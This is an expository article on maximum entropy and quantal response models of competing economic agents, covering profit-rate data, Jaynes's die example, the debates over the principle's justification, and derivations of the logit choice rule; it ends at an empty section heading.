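# Maximum entropy and quantal response equilibrium in models of competing agents

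## Competing agents, imperfect choice and entropy: the background

Maximum entropy and quantal response models describe competing agents who choose sensibly but imperfectly. Game theorists use them to predict how often players will pick each move. Economists also start from market results, such as prices or profits, and use the models to try to infer the behaviour that produced them, usually without records of individual decisions.

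Profit rates are the standard example. A firm may move capital into a line of business where it sees high profits and out of one where profits are poor. Entry tends to raise output and lower prices, which reduces the profit rate for firms already there, and exit has the reverse effect, as Adam Smith argued in 1776. Scharfenaker and Foley (2017), in *Quantal Response Statistical Equilibrium in Economic Interactions*, applied this idea to 285,698 observations from the accounts of more than 24,000 listed North American firms between 1962 and 2014. They could calculate each firm's profit rate (revenue minus operating costs, divided by total assets) but could not see whether the firm was entering or leaving its market.

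The profit rates in these accounts never converge to a single value. Scharfenaker and Semieniuk (2016) found in *A statistical equilibrium approach to the distribution of profit rates* that these rates follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and straight sides on a logarithmic scale. The shape held across the whole economy and within individual industries. The obvious explanation for this pattern involves decisions that nobody recorded.

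In this example, the outcome x is the profit rate and the action a is to enter or exit. The joint distribution f[a, x] fully describes the system by giving the share of firms with each combination of action and profit rate. The accounts give only the total for each x. If 1,000 firms earn 15 per cent, the accounts fit 900 entering and 100 leaving just as well as 500 doing each, and the same is true at every other profit rate. Data on more firms would not help, because the split would still be missing, so the extra information has to come from theory.

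*Implications of Quantal Response Statistical Equilibrium* (Scharfenaker, 2019) describes the same gap in other settings. Share prices are public, but the system-wide pattern of individual buying and selling is not, and income statistics don't record the job decisions behind them. Ordinary statistical models of choice are enough when an analyst has data on both the choices and the circumstances, as in studies of how commuters pick a route.

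### Payoffs, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A theory of behaviour starts from what the agents want. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for an agent, such as profit for a firm or money for a subject in an experiment. When the result depends on chance or on other people, the agent multiplies each possible payoff by its probability and adds the products to get an expected payoff.

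A small game adapted from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, illustrates the other terms. Two players each choose between two locations. Location 2 always pays 0.5. Location 1 pays 1.25 to a player who is alone there but, because of crowding, only 0.25 to each player if both choose it. If the other player chooses location 1 with probability p, the expected payoff from choosing it is 1.25 − p.

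A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities, one for each action, such as "location 1 with probability 0.6, location 2 with probability 0.4". A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. Here that means location 1 whenever p is below 0.75 and location 2 whenever p is above it. At exactly 0.75 the two locations pay the same, so any mixture is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. If both players choose location 1 with probability 0.75, neither can gain by changing, and that is a Nash equilibrium. (The game has two more, in which one player goes to location 1 and the other stays away.)

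The best response changes abruptly. At p = 0.74, location 1 is better by 0.01 and the player goes there with certainty. At p = 0.76, it is worse by 0.01 and the player never goes. At p = 0, the advantage is 0.75, but the player behaves just as at p = 0.74. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, identify a basic assumption behind Nash equilibrium, that only the sign of a payoff difference matters and not its size.

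People do not always choose the best option. When early psychologists asked subjects which of two lights was brighter, the subjects seldom erred if the difference was large, but came close to guessing as it shrank to nothing. Choices in games are also imperfect. In the centipede game, two players pass a growing sum back and forth until one of them takes it. In every Nash equilibrium the first player takes it immediately, but fewer than 10 per cent of laboratory subjects do. When experimenters raised the possible payoffs to thousands of dollars, subjects took the money early more often, but still far from always.

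### Bounded rationality

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed bounded rationality as an alternative to the assumption that agents always find the best option. A boundedly rational agent has limited information, time or ability to compute. *A Maximum Entropy Model of Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Prior Beliefs* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) adds that information may also be costly to acquire.

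An agent who examines a decision only partly will sometimes miss the best action, and which action it takes instead depends on what it happened to notice. A modeller cannot observe what the agent noticed, and so can at most assign a probability to each action. A reasonable probability rule should make mistakes that lose a lot of payoff rarer than mistakes that lose little. Perfect rationality is the special case in which the best action has probability one.

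Choices may also look random because they depend on variables economists cannot see. Two firms facing the same profit rate may act differently because one has a loan falling due, and neither is making a mistake. Goeree and colleagues note in their 2018 primer that economists more commonly interpret the noise this way. The same formula can describe both mistakes and unobserved variables, so it is risky to treat noisy choices alone as a measure of how irrational anyone is.

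### Entropy, relative entropy and Lagrange multipliers

These models need a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. They use entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced for the study of communication:

$$H[p] = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A fair coin has entropy ln 2, or 0.693, the highest possible value for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has entropy −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325. A coin with two heads has entropy zero.

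Entropy can also be interpreted by counting sequences. About 10^29 sequences of 100 tosses contain exactly 50 heads, and only about 1.7 × 10^13 contain exactly 90. For long sequences, entropy is roughly the logarithm of that count, divided by the number of tosses. Scharfenaker (2020), in *Statistical Equilibrium Methods in Analytical Political Economy*, uses this interpretation to explain that high-entropy distributions matter for large systems because far more arrangements of the individual members produce them than produce low-entropy ones.

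Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The relative entropy of the 90/10 coin, with the fair coin as reference, is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping the two coins gives 0.511, so relative entropy is not a distance in the everyday sense, and anyone who reports one has to state which distribution is the reference.

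Relative entropy can be used directly to fit models. If 100 tosses give 90 heads, the data are less likely under the fair-coin hypothesis than under the 90/10 hypothesis by a factor of exp(100 × 0.368), or about 10^16. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, write the likelihood of any sample sorted into categories in this form. For such data, the model with the smallest relative entropy from the observed frequencies also makes the data most probable.

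The last concept is the Lagrange multiplier, which is used when maximising one quantity under a limit on another. It measures how fast the maximum rises as the limit is loosened. For example, the largest rectangle that 100 metres of fence can enclose is a square of 625 square metres. The multiplier on the fence's length is 12.5, because one more metre would add about 12.5 square metres. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price.

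*Information theory and behavior* (Foley, 2020) models an agent that maximises expected payoff while keeping the entropy of its mixed strategy above some minimum. Foley calls the multiplier on this constraint the agent's "behavior temperature", T. It is the expected payoff the agent would gain, per unit of entropy, if the minimum were lowered slightly, so T has the same units as payoff. An agent with a low T responds to small differences in payoff.

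Modellers thus use entropy both to describe the limits of the agent, as Foley does, and to describe their own ignorance when they have to choose among many joint distributions that fit the same data. The first use is more open to challenge. The psychologist Duncan Luce objected that the options in information theory are interchangeable and have no internal structure, unlike the things people choose between. Shannon reportedly regarded applications outside communication as suspect. Harré (2021), in *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics*, reports both doubts and considers them less damaging than Luce did, though he thinks firm conclusions are a long way off. Luce's objection has much less force against the second use, which involves no claim about anybody's mind. A reader could accept a market model as a careful summary of incomplete data and still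 doubt that its T measures attention.

### Games and markets

The two main families of model differ in what the agents respond to. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is for games, in which a few players respond to each other. The modeller knows the payoffs for every combination of moves, as in the two-location game above, and completes the model by requiring that the probabilities players expect of one another equal their actual choice probabilities. Experimenters generally see every move, so they can compare predicted choice frequencies with observed ones.

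Quantal response statistical equilibrium (QRSE) is for markets with very many agents. In a sample of 24,000 firms, no firm keeps track of every rival. Each firm responds to profit rates, which result from the combined actions of all the firms. Scharfenaker and Foley therefore represent competition with an upper limit on the gap between the profit rates that go with entry and those that go with exit, each weighted by how common the action is, rather than modelling how individual firms compete with each other. They point out that QRE has no counterpart to this limit.

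In a QRSE model, each entry or exit must have some effect on prices, however small. Without this feedback, nothing would limit the spread of profit rates. In the textbook theory of perfect competition, by contrast, a single firm has no effect on prices.

"Equilibrium" also means something different in the two settings. In a QRE, it is a set of choice probabilities that agree with the players' beliefs. In a QRSE, it is a stable distribution of outcomes, within which individual firms keep rising and falling. Physicists treat a gas the same way, predicting the spread of molecular speeds without following any molecule. But many different step-by-step accounts of how firms behave share the same averages, and a QRSE model cannot distinguish between them. Predicting how one particular competitor will react to another requires a game with specified payoffs. Scharfenaker and Foley left the exact mathematical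 relation between the two approaches as an open problem in 2017.

### Where the methods came from

Models of competing agents that use maximum entropy and quantal response equilibrium draw on two lines of work, one on entropy and one on imperfect choice. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) introduced the measure of entropy. Jaynes's *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957) used it as the basis for a rule of inference, the maximum entropy principle, which he described as giving the "least biased estimate possible on the given information". On choice, Simon wrote about bounded rationality in 1955, and Luce published his theory of probabilistic choice in 1959. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden made the logit rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(payoff/T), a practical tool for analysing data on individual decisions. Richard McKelvey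 and Thomas Palfrey introduced noisy choice into game theory in 1995 and named the result quantal response equilibrium. In 2003 Christopher Sims modelled limited attention as a limit on how much information an agent can process, an approach known as rational inattention. Scharfenaker and Foley combined the two lines in 2017 with quantal response statistical equilibrium (QRSE), and other economists soon applied it to housing, wages and the adoption of new technology. Evans and Prokopenko extended QRSE in 2021 to agents who start with prior beliefs and incur a penalty, measured by relative entropy, for moving away from them.

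### The order of work

Someone who builds one of these models goes through roughly the following steps, and often has to go back.

1. Define the outcome and the possible actions, and establish which of them the data cover. If the data include the actions, a simpler model of choice may be enough.
2. State what is known. Foley and Scharfenaker separate direct observations, which enter through the likelihood, from knowledge about averages or feedbacks, which restricts the candidate distributions before any data come in.
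3. Specify what the agents respond to, and derive the rule that turns payoffs into choice probabilities.
4. Close the model, with consistent beliefs in a game or with a limit on the entry-exit gap in a market.
5. Solve it and estimate the unknown parameters. Nobody can look up the size of the entry-exit gap in company accounts, so its multiplier becomes one more quantity to estimate.
6. Check the fit. Scharfenaker's 2019 paper treats a failure to reproduce the observed pattern as a sign that the constraints are wrong or incomplete. Success is weaker evidence. Researchers have explained a lopsided QRSE distribution by disappointed expectations, by different attitudes to buying and selling, and by the cost of entering or leaving a market.
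7. Interpret the parameters as averages over a population. Scharfenaker and Foley warn against reading the "typical agent" as a claim that all agents are alike. They also warn that the unmodified method fails on data from a system out of equilibrium, or on data that mix several equilibria, so a sample that spans a crash and a boom may need splitting before anyone fits a curve to it.

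## Choosing the least-biased distribution: the maximum entropy principle

Company accounts that omit entry and exit fit many joint distributions equally well, so a modeller needs a rule for choosing one. The maximum entropy principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy everything the modeller knows. Deciding when to trust the result takes longer than the few lines of algebra needed to derive it, because the method produces a tidy distribution as readily from poor or irrelevant information as from good information.

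### The procedure

The modeller first lists the possible states, such as the six faces of a die, or every combination of an action with a band of profit rates. The next step is to write each piece of knowledge as an expected value. If a quantity f_k has the value f_k(i) in state i, and its average is F_k, the constraint is that the sum of p_i f_k(i) over all states equals F_k. The probabilities must also add up to one. The modeller then maximises entropy with one Lagrange multiplier per constraint:

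$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i - \alpha\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big) - \sum_k \lambda_k\Big(\sum_i p_i f_k(i) - F_k\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero gives −ln p_i − 1 − α − Σ λ_k f_k(i) = 0, and therefore

$$p_i = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(i)\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_i \exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(i)\Big)$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponent contains everything the modeller knows, with one term per constraint. The solution is unique because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, as Korbel (2026) explains in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*. The modeller finds the multipliers by substituting the solution back into the constraints, usually on a computer. A multiplier of zero means that its constraint does not change the solution.

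Many familiar distributions are solutions to maximum entropy problems. With no constraint, the solution is uniform. Fixing the average squared distance from a centre gives the normal distribution, and fixing the average absolute distance gives the Laplace distribution, which Scharfenaker and Semieniuk found in profit rates. Their finding doesn't prove that competition fixes the average absolute distance, since other constraints can produce almost the same curve.

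### A die with an average of 4.5

The standard example comes from Jaynes's *Brandeis Lectures* (1963). Someone has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss.

There are six states and one constraint, so p_i is proportional to exp(−λi). Trial and error is enough to find λ. At λ = 0 the average is 3.5, which is too low. At −0.3 it is 4.33, and at −0.4 it is 4.57. A straight line between those two points suggests −0.372, and the exact answer, to three decimals, is −0.371. Each face is then exp(0.371), or 1.449, times as likely as the face below it. (For readers who would rather use a computer, Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* sets the problem up in Python.)

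The table compares this solution with another die that also averages 4.5, whose probabilities rise in a straight line.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |
| Straight line | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |

The multiplier is a shadow price here too. Raising the required average from 4.5 to 4.6 would change the maximum entropy by about −0.037. If the reported average were 7, there would be no solution, and the modeller would know that something was wrong. A false report of 4.5 would still give a solution, so the method would not reveal the error.

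### What "least biased" means

For Jaynes, the least-biased distribution should contain no assumption beyond the constraints. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* summarises his standard as using "all and only the information available". This differs from the statistical sense of "unbiased", which describes an estimator that is right on average over repeated samples.

The reported die could show only fours and fives, each half the time. That also averages 4.5, but its entropy is just 0.693, and choosing it would mean claiming, without support from the report, that the other four faces never come up. It is much harder to identify an unsupported claim in the straight-line die, whose entropy is less than 0.02 below the maximum. Close cases like this therefore require a reason to use entropy rather than some other measure of spread. The three main arguments for entropy are based on counting,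 consistency and worst-case losses.

### Counting arrangements

Korbel's example is a roll of five dice that totals 19. The faces 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can land in 120 different orders, while four fours and a three can land in only 5. If every order is equally likely, the first combination is 24 times as probable as the second, though both have the same average.

The number of orders is roughly exp(nH) for n tosses, so the imbalance grows exponentially with n. In 1,000 tosses, the small difference between the two dice in the table gives the maximum entropy frequencies tens of millions of times as many orders as the other die's. Jaynes's *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1979) takes its title from this effect.

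Sanov's theorem extends the argument to cases where the starting probabilities are unequal. If n samples come from a distribution q, the chance of seeing frequencies p falls off as exp(−nD(p‖q)), where D is relative entropy. When a large sample has an unlikely average, its frequencies are almost certainly those with the smallest relative entropy to q among all frequencies with that average. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) treats this as the concrete justification for maximum entropy, and the argument is strong where its premises hold.

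The ordinary procedure assumes that each unit can occupy any state regardless of the others and of its own past. Korbel gives a simple process that violates this assumption, jumping to some lower-numbered state at each step and starting again when it reaches the bottom. No average is fixed, so the ordinary procedure would give every state the same probability. Counting the possible paths instead shows that the process visits state i in proportion to 1/i. Markets may also violate the assumption, for instance if firms imitate each other or cannot return to a market they have left. A modeller then has to count differently or add a constraint that captures the dependence.

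### Consistency

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson approached the problem without any reference to uncertainty or counting. They asked what conditions a rule of inference must meet to avoid contradicting itself. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list five:

- the answer is unique;
- relabelling the states does not change it;
- it does not matter whether one treats separate groups of states one at a time or together;
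- the same is true of independent constraints on independent systems;
- with no information, the answer is uniform.

Jos Uffink proved that these conditions allow maximising (Σ p_i^q)^{1/(1−q)} for any positive q, with Shannon's entropy corresponding to the limit as q approaches 1. Shore and Johnson's earlier conclusion that only Shannon's entropy meets all of the conditions was therefore too strong.

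An example with two dice shows where the extra possibilities come from. Suppose each die averages 4.5, and we don't know whether they influence each other. Maximizing Shannon's entropy makes them independent, so the probability of a double six is 0.347 × 0.347, or 0.121. With other values of q, the dice are correlated. Shore and Johnson assumed in their proof that the probabilities should multiply. But not knowing whether the dice are linked is different from knowing that they aren't, as *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) also points out.

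Sakthivadivel (2025), in *The relation of bias with risk in empirically constrained inferences*, defends the older conclusion by arguing that any other choice creates spurious correlations between independent samples. That is a good reason to assume independence by default, but it is still a substantive assumption. Competing firms affect one another, and a maximum entropy model leaves the effect out unless the modeller puts it into the constraints. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, describe the principle as the only rule consistent with rationality, invariance and independence. "Independence" in that description has to include this stronger assumption.

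### The smallest worst-case loss

Suppose a forecaster who knows only that the die averages 4.5 announces probabilities q for its faces, then loses −ln q(x) when face x comes up. This log loss is large when the forecaster thought the outcome nearly impossible. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, develop Flemming Topsøe's 1979 result that the maximum entropy distribution is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

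The proof is short when the constraint is an average. Under the maximum entropy forecast, the loss on face i is ln Z + λi, which is linear in i, so the expected loss depends only on the average of i. It is ln Z + 4.5λ, or 1.614, for every die that averages 4.5, whether the die shows only fours and fives or only ones and sixes. No other forecast can guarantee an expected loss this low. If the true distribution is the maximum entropy one, a different forecast q has an expected loss of 1.614 plus the relative entropy of that distribution from q, which is positive.

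The straight-line forecast, for example, has an expected loss of 1.94 if the die shows a one with probability 0.3 and a six with probability 0.7. A forecaster who ignored the reported average and gave every face a probability of one sixth would have a loss of 1.79 on every roll.

The guarantee is for log loss, the natural measure for compressing data or for a gambler who wants capital to grow as fast as possible. A different loss calls for a different version of entropy, and Grünwald and Dawid work out the general theory. They do not say whether anyone should minimise worst-case loss. For a modeller of markets, the worst-case argument is less persuasive than the counting argument, because nothing in a market chooses the distribution of profit rates to maximise the forecaster's loss.

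### When the constraints leave out behaviour

A maximum entropy model can fit its data perfectly and still contain nothing about the question at hand. Take the company accounts again, and suppose that the modeller knows the distribution of profit rates exactly and knows nothing else. The entropy of the joint distribution splits into two parts:

$$H\big[f[a,x]\big] = H\big[f[x]\big] + \sum_x f[x]\, H\big[f[a \mid x]\big]$$

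The data fix the first part. The second part is the uncertainty about the action at a given profit rate, averaged over all profit rates, and it is highest when entry and exit each have probability one half at every profit rate. Actions in the solution are therefore uniform and independent of outcomes. For example, half the firms that earn 2 per cent enter and half leave, and the split is the same among firms that earn 40 per cent.

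Scharfenaker and Foley (2017) worked through this case before adding any economics to their model, and took the result to mean that the constraints held no information about behaviour. An analyst could easily misread it as showing that firms ignore profits, and a test of fit would not reveal the mistake, because the model reproduces the observed profit rates exactly.

Adding a true constraint does not always make actions depend on outcomes. Suppose the modeller also learns that 60 per cent of firms are entering. The solution becomes a 60/40 split at every profit rate, so actions are still independent of outcomes. Only a constraint that connects the two can change that. QRSE models connect them in two ways, through a choice rule and a limit on the gap between entry and exit. Anyone judging such a model should find out which constraint makes the action probabilities vary with the outcome, and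 what evidence besides the fit supports it.

### Describing the states differently

Suppose a modeller knows only that a price lies between 1 and 100 dollars. Applying maximum entropy to the price itself spreads the probability evenly, which gives a 9 per cent chance that the price is below 10 dollars. Applying it to the logarithm of the price gives a 50 per cent chance, even though the modeller's information is the same.

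The usual solution is to replace entropy with relative entropy and choose the distribution p closest to a reference distribution m. A change of variable transforms p and m together, so the answer stays the same. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) lists this kind of invariance among the basic self-consistency conditions that Shore and Johnson imposed. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) credits their approach with a method that applies directly to continuous quantities.

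This removes the inconsistency, but the modeller still has to choose m. A modeller who sorts profit rates into bands of equal width and maximises ordinary entropy has chosen a uniform reference over profit rates, perhaps without noticing. For prices or wages, where proportional changes often matter more than absolute ones, a uniform reference over logarithms may be just as reasonable. Refitting the model with the other reference is a useful check on whether the conclusions depend on this choice.

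### Maximum entropy and Bayesian updating

A Bayesian starts with prior probabilities and revises them by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities that tomorrow's evidence might produce, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that maximum entropy violates this requirement, and Teddy Seidenfeld pressed the objection in 1986.

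The die shows the conflict. Before any report of the average, maximum entropy gives each face probability 1/6, so faces 1 and 6 together have probability 1/3, as do faces 3 and 4. If the reported average is 4.5 or 2.5, faces 1 and 6 together have probability 0.402, and faces 3 and 4 have 0.280. Any average other than 3.5 makes the outer pair more likely than the middle pair, so someone who follows the rule knows in advance which way any such report will move these probabilities. The Bayesian requirement can therefore hold only if that person was certain from the start that the average would be 3.5.

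Jaynes answered that a statement about an expected value is not an event, so it cannot be evidence in Bayes' theorem. This is formally correct, but people learn expected values from reports and experiments, and receiving a report is an event that can serve as evidence.

Another defence of minimising relative entropy is that it agrees with Bayes' rule wherever it clearly should. If we learn that the die landed on an even number, both methods assign probability one third to each of 2, 4 and 6. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) shows that Bayes' rule is a special case of minimising relative entropy wherever the meaning of conditioning is unambiguous.

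They also agree about averages over very large samples, though only in a limited sense. Someone who considers every sequence of tosses equally likely, and then learns that a huge sample averaged 4.5, should give any one toss in that sample roughly the maximum entropy probabilities. But considering all sequences equally likely amounts to being sure that the die is fair, so the same person should still give each face a probability of one sixth on the next toss, which is the toss Jaynes asked about.

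Someone who suspects the die is loaded needs a prior over the ways it might be loaded, and the answer depends on that prior. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, solved the problem by Bayesian methods and reported answers that "depart radically" from Jaynes's and are much more probable.

### Sample averages as known expectations

In Jaynes's problem, the calculation treats 4.5 as an exact expected value, although it is a sample average. If the sample was 20 tosses, the standard error of the average is about 0.34. Raising or lowering the average by that much changes the maximum entropy probability of a six from 0.35 to about 0.43 or 0.28. With 10,000 tosses the standard error is about 0.015, and a shift of that size hardly changes the probability. The procedure gives 0.347 in both cases, without a measure of its uncertainty.

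One remedy is to treat the exponential formula as a statistical model with an unknown parameter λ. Matching the sample average is then the same as choosing the λ that makes the data most probable, and standard methods give a margin of error. However, the exponential form becomes a hypothesis that can be tested against the full record of tosses, so an analyst who has that record shouldn't reduce it to an average.

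### Maximum entropy as a Bayesian prior

Foley and Scharfenaker try to settle the relation between the two methods by making Bayes' theorem the starting point. They acknowledge that the literature is divided, with some researchers deriving Bayes' theorem from maximum entropy and others the reverse. In their version, the unknown is the true frequency distribution q, and before seeing any data they give each candidate q a prior probability proportional to exp(H[q]). Higher-entropy candidates are more probable from the start. Theoretical constraints need hold only approximately, and candidates that come closer to satisfying them are also more probable. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives

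$$P[q \mid p] \;\propto\; e^{-D(q\,\|\,\hat q)}\; e^{-N D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where p is the observed distribution, N is the number of observations, and q̂ is the maximum entropy distribution under the constraints.

With no data, N is zero and the most probable q is q̂, so Jaynes's procedure is a special case. As N grows, the data get more weight, so 10,000 tosses count for more than 20, which deals with the problem of sample averages. The method also avoids treating a theoretical expectation as an observed event. It does not help with the choice between x and log x, since the entropy in the prior still depends on how the modeller divides up the states.

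In a market model the multipliers and the other parameters are unknown too. The exact way to estimate them is to average over every possible q, which is usually impractical. Foley and Scharfenaker therefore use an approximation in which the probability of a set of parameters θ is

$$P[\theta \mid p] \;\approx\; P[\theta]\; e^{-N D(p\,\|\,\hat q_\theta)}$$

Here the maximum entropy distribution, q̂, replaces the average over all the candidate distributions. They say this approximation is good when the prior is sharply concentrated around q̂, which they equate with the system being close to statistical equilibrium. Otherwise, the full average is necessary.

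The condition is demanding because the approximation needs a prior narrower than the likelihood, which itself narrows with every observation. The preference for entropy, as written, is too weak to provide this, since exp(H) makes a fair die only six times as probable as one that always lands on six. The prior's concentration therefore has to come from assuming that the system has settled so close to the maximum entropy curve that only sampling noise separates the data from it.

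In a large sample, a mistake here would be hard to see in the estimates. With the 285,698 profit rates in Scharfenaker and Foley's data, a difference of 0.0001 in relative entropy between two sets of parameters corresponds to odds of more than a trillion to one. Data from a market that was still adjusting could therefore produce estimates that look extremely precise but are wrong.

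## Deriving the choice rule of a boundedly rational agent

A market model needs a rule that turns payoffs into choice probabilities, because a modeller cannot infer who enters and who leaves from profit rates alone. The usual one is the logit rule, with probabilities proportional to exp(payoff/T). Several different sets of assumptions lead to this formula, so a modeller cannot infer from a good fit which of them is true.

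### An agent with a minimum entropy

Let U[a] be the payoff of action a, and f[a] the probability that the agent chooses it. (In a market both depend on the outcome x, and f[a] becomes f[a|x].) As in Foley's model, the agent wants the highest expected payoff but cannot bring the entropy of its choices below some minimum, H_min. With a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, and a multiplier T for the entropy limit, the Lagrangian is

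$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a f[a]\,U[a] - \lambda\Big(\sum_a f[a] - 1\Big) + T\Big(-\sum_a f[a]\ln f[a] - H_{min}\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each f[a] to zero gives

$$U[a] - \lambda - T(\ln f[a] + 1) = 0$$

and therefore ln f[a] = U[a]/T − 1 − λ/T. Only U[a]/T differs between actions. The rest is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, so

$$f[a] = \frac{e^{U[a]/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{U[a']/T}}$$

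The Lagrangian in Evans and Prokopenko has a minus sign in front of the payoff. Taken literally, this sign would make the worst action the most likely, but their final formula is correct.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with payoffs of 2 and 0. At T = 1 the odds of choosing the better action are exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.88. At T = 4 the odds are exp(0.5), or 1.6 to 1, and the probability is 0.62. The entropy of the choice is 0.365 at T = 1 and 0.663 at T = 4, where it is close to the 0.693 of a fair coin toss. Since T is the shadow price of the entropy constraint, lowering the minimum entropy by 0.01 would raise the expected payoff by about 0.01 at T = 1 and 0.04 at T = 4.

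### An observer who knows the average payoff

The same formula follows without assuming any limit on the agent. Suppose an observer knows nothing about the agent's choices except that they earn at least Ū on average. This is the earlier problem of the die with a known average, with payoffs in place of the numbers on the faces. The maximum entropy solution therefore has the same exponential form, with f[a] proportional to exp(βU[a]), where β is the multiplier on the average payoff. This is the logit rule with precision β = 1/T.

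In the example, an observer who learns that the agent earns at least 1.762 on average will assign a probability of 0.88 to the better action, and the entropy of that assignment is 0.365. An agent with a minimum entropy of 0.365 will earn 1.762. The two problems are dual, meaning that the constraint in each is the solution value of the other. (If the observer knew only that the agent earns at least 0.9, the constraint would have no effect, because random choice already earns 1.)

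*An Information Theory Approach to the Stock and Cryptocurrency Market* (2023) derives investors' behaviour in this way and compares the minimum payoff to Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people settle for a good enough option.

### Whose entropy is it?

The choice rule can be derived with entropy representing either a limit on the agent or the observer's ignorance. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat the first derivation as a principle of bounded rational choice and the second as a principle of estimation.

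Using maximum entropy to predict a player's choices is easy to confuse with modelling the player as boundedly rational, because both can give the same choice rule. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) uses maximum entropy to predict how a player will choose, and says that the prediction is not based on an experimental model of human behaviour. It also notes that a player who minimises the cost of computing a strategy, subject to an aspiration level for the payoff, would choose in exactly the same way.

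Choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish agents who choose randomly from agents who differ in ways the observer cannot see. Suppose 1,000 firms each enter a market with probability 0.88, while in another group of 1,000, 880 always enter and 120 always stay out because their loans are due. A survey would find about 880 entrants in both groups, and a modeller would estimate the same T. The modeller could tell the groups apart by observing the same firms several times, since firms in the first group would vary their choices and those in the second would not. Another test is to change the agents' resources, such as the time they have to decide, while keeping the observer's information the same. Company accounts usually allow neither test.

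One response is to treat T purely as a predictive parameter. Harré recounts the long-standing view in economics, associated with Milton Friedman and Ken Binmore, that people only behave as if they maximised utility and that the theory is not meant to describe how they think. A modeller who takes this view of T cannot say that traders in a market with a higher T are less rational.

### Starting from a prior belief

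An agent at a very high T in the models above picks every action equally often. Real agents who have not thought about a decision usually have a default, and for most firms in most years the default is to stay put. Ortega and Braun therefore start with a probability for each action before any deliberation, the prior belief p[a], and limit how far the agent can move away from it. The distance is the relative entropy of f from p:

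$$\max_f \sum_a f[a]\,U[a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a f[a]\ln\frac{f[a]}{p[a]} \le d$$

The condition for each action is now U[a] − λ − T(ln f[a] − ln p[a] + 1) = 0, which gives

$$f[a] = \frac{p[a]\,e^{U[a]/T}}{\sum_{a'} p[a']\,e^{U[a']/T}}$$

When the prior gives N actions equal probability, the relative entropy is ln N minus the entropy of f. An upper bound on the relative entropy is therefore a lower bound on the entropy of f, and the choice rule reduces to plain logit. The agent's entropy has a minimum because the agent can process only so much information, not because it prefers to be random. The entropy is the uncertainty left after it has done so.

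As T grows without limit, the agent's choice probabilities approach its prior. As T approaches zero, the agent becomes certain to take the best action with a positive prior. It never takes an action with a prior of zero, however good the action is, so a modeller should be reluctant to assign a zero prior. Ortega and Braun also allow T to be negative, which describes an agent that seeks the worst outcome and can be useful for modelling a hostile environment.

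The table shows the probability of choosing the better action in the earlier example, with an even prior and with a prior of 0.2 on that action.

| | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| T = 4 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The agent in the bottom right corner usually takes the worse action because its prior habit outweighs the difference in payoffs. Multiplying by p[a] has the same effect as adding T ln p[a] to the payoff, so a prior of 0.2 against 0.8 lowers the better action's relative payoff by 1.39T. This exceeds its payoff advantage of 2 once T is above 1.44. With two actions and a single T, no set of choices can distinguish a prior from a fixed difference in payoffs, so the modeller has to get the prior from another source, such as earlier behaviour.

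Relative entropy is one of many possible measures of the cost of deliberation. Ortega and Braun derive it from three conditions: the cost of narrowing down the options depends only on probabilities, reaching a less probable state costs more, and the costs of successive steps add up. Narrowing eight options to one must then cost the same in one step as in three halvings, and only a logarithm has that property. Whether costs add up depends on how the agent thinks. An agent who searches at random for one particular option needs eight draws on average when there are eight options and 64 when there are 64, although the logarithm only doubles. If the cost is proportional to the number of draws, the logit rule is not optimal.

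Sweeney and colleagues review a parallel derivation in active inference, a neuroscience theory in which agents act to minimise expected surprise. The derivation gives the same product of prior and exponential, with habits as the prior.

### Is constrained optimising harder than optimising?

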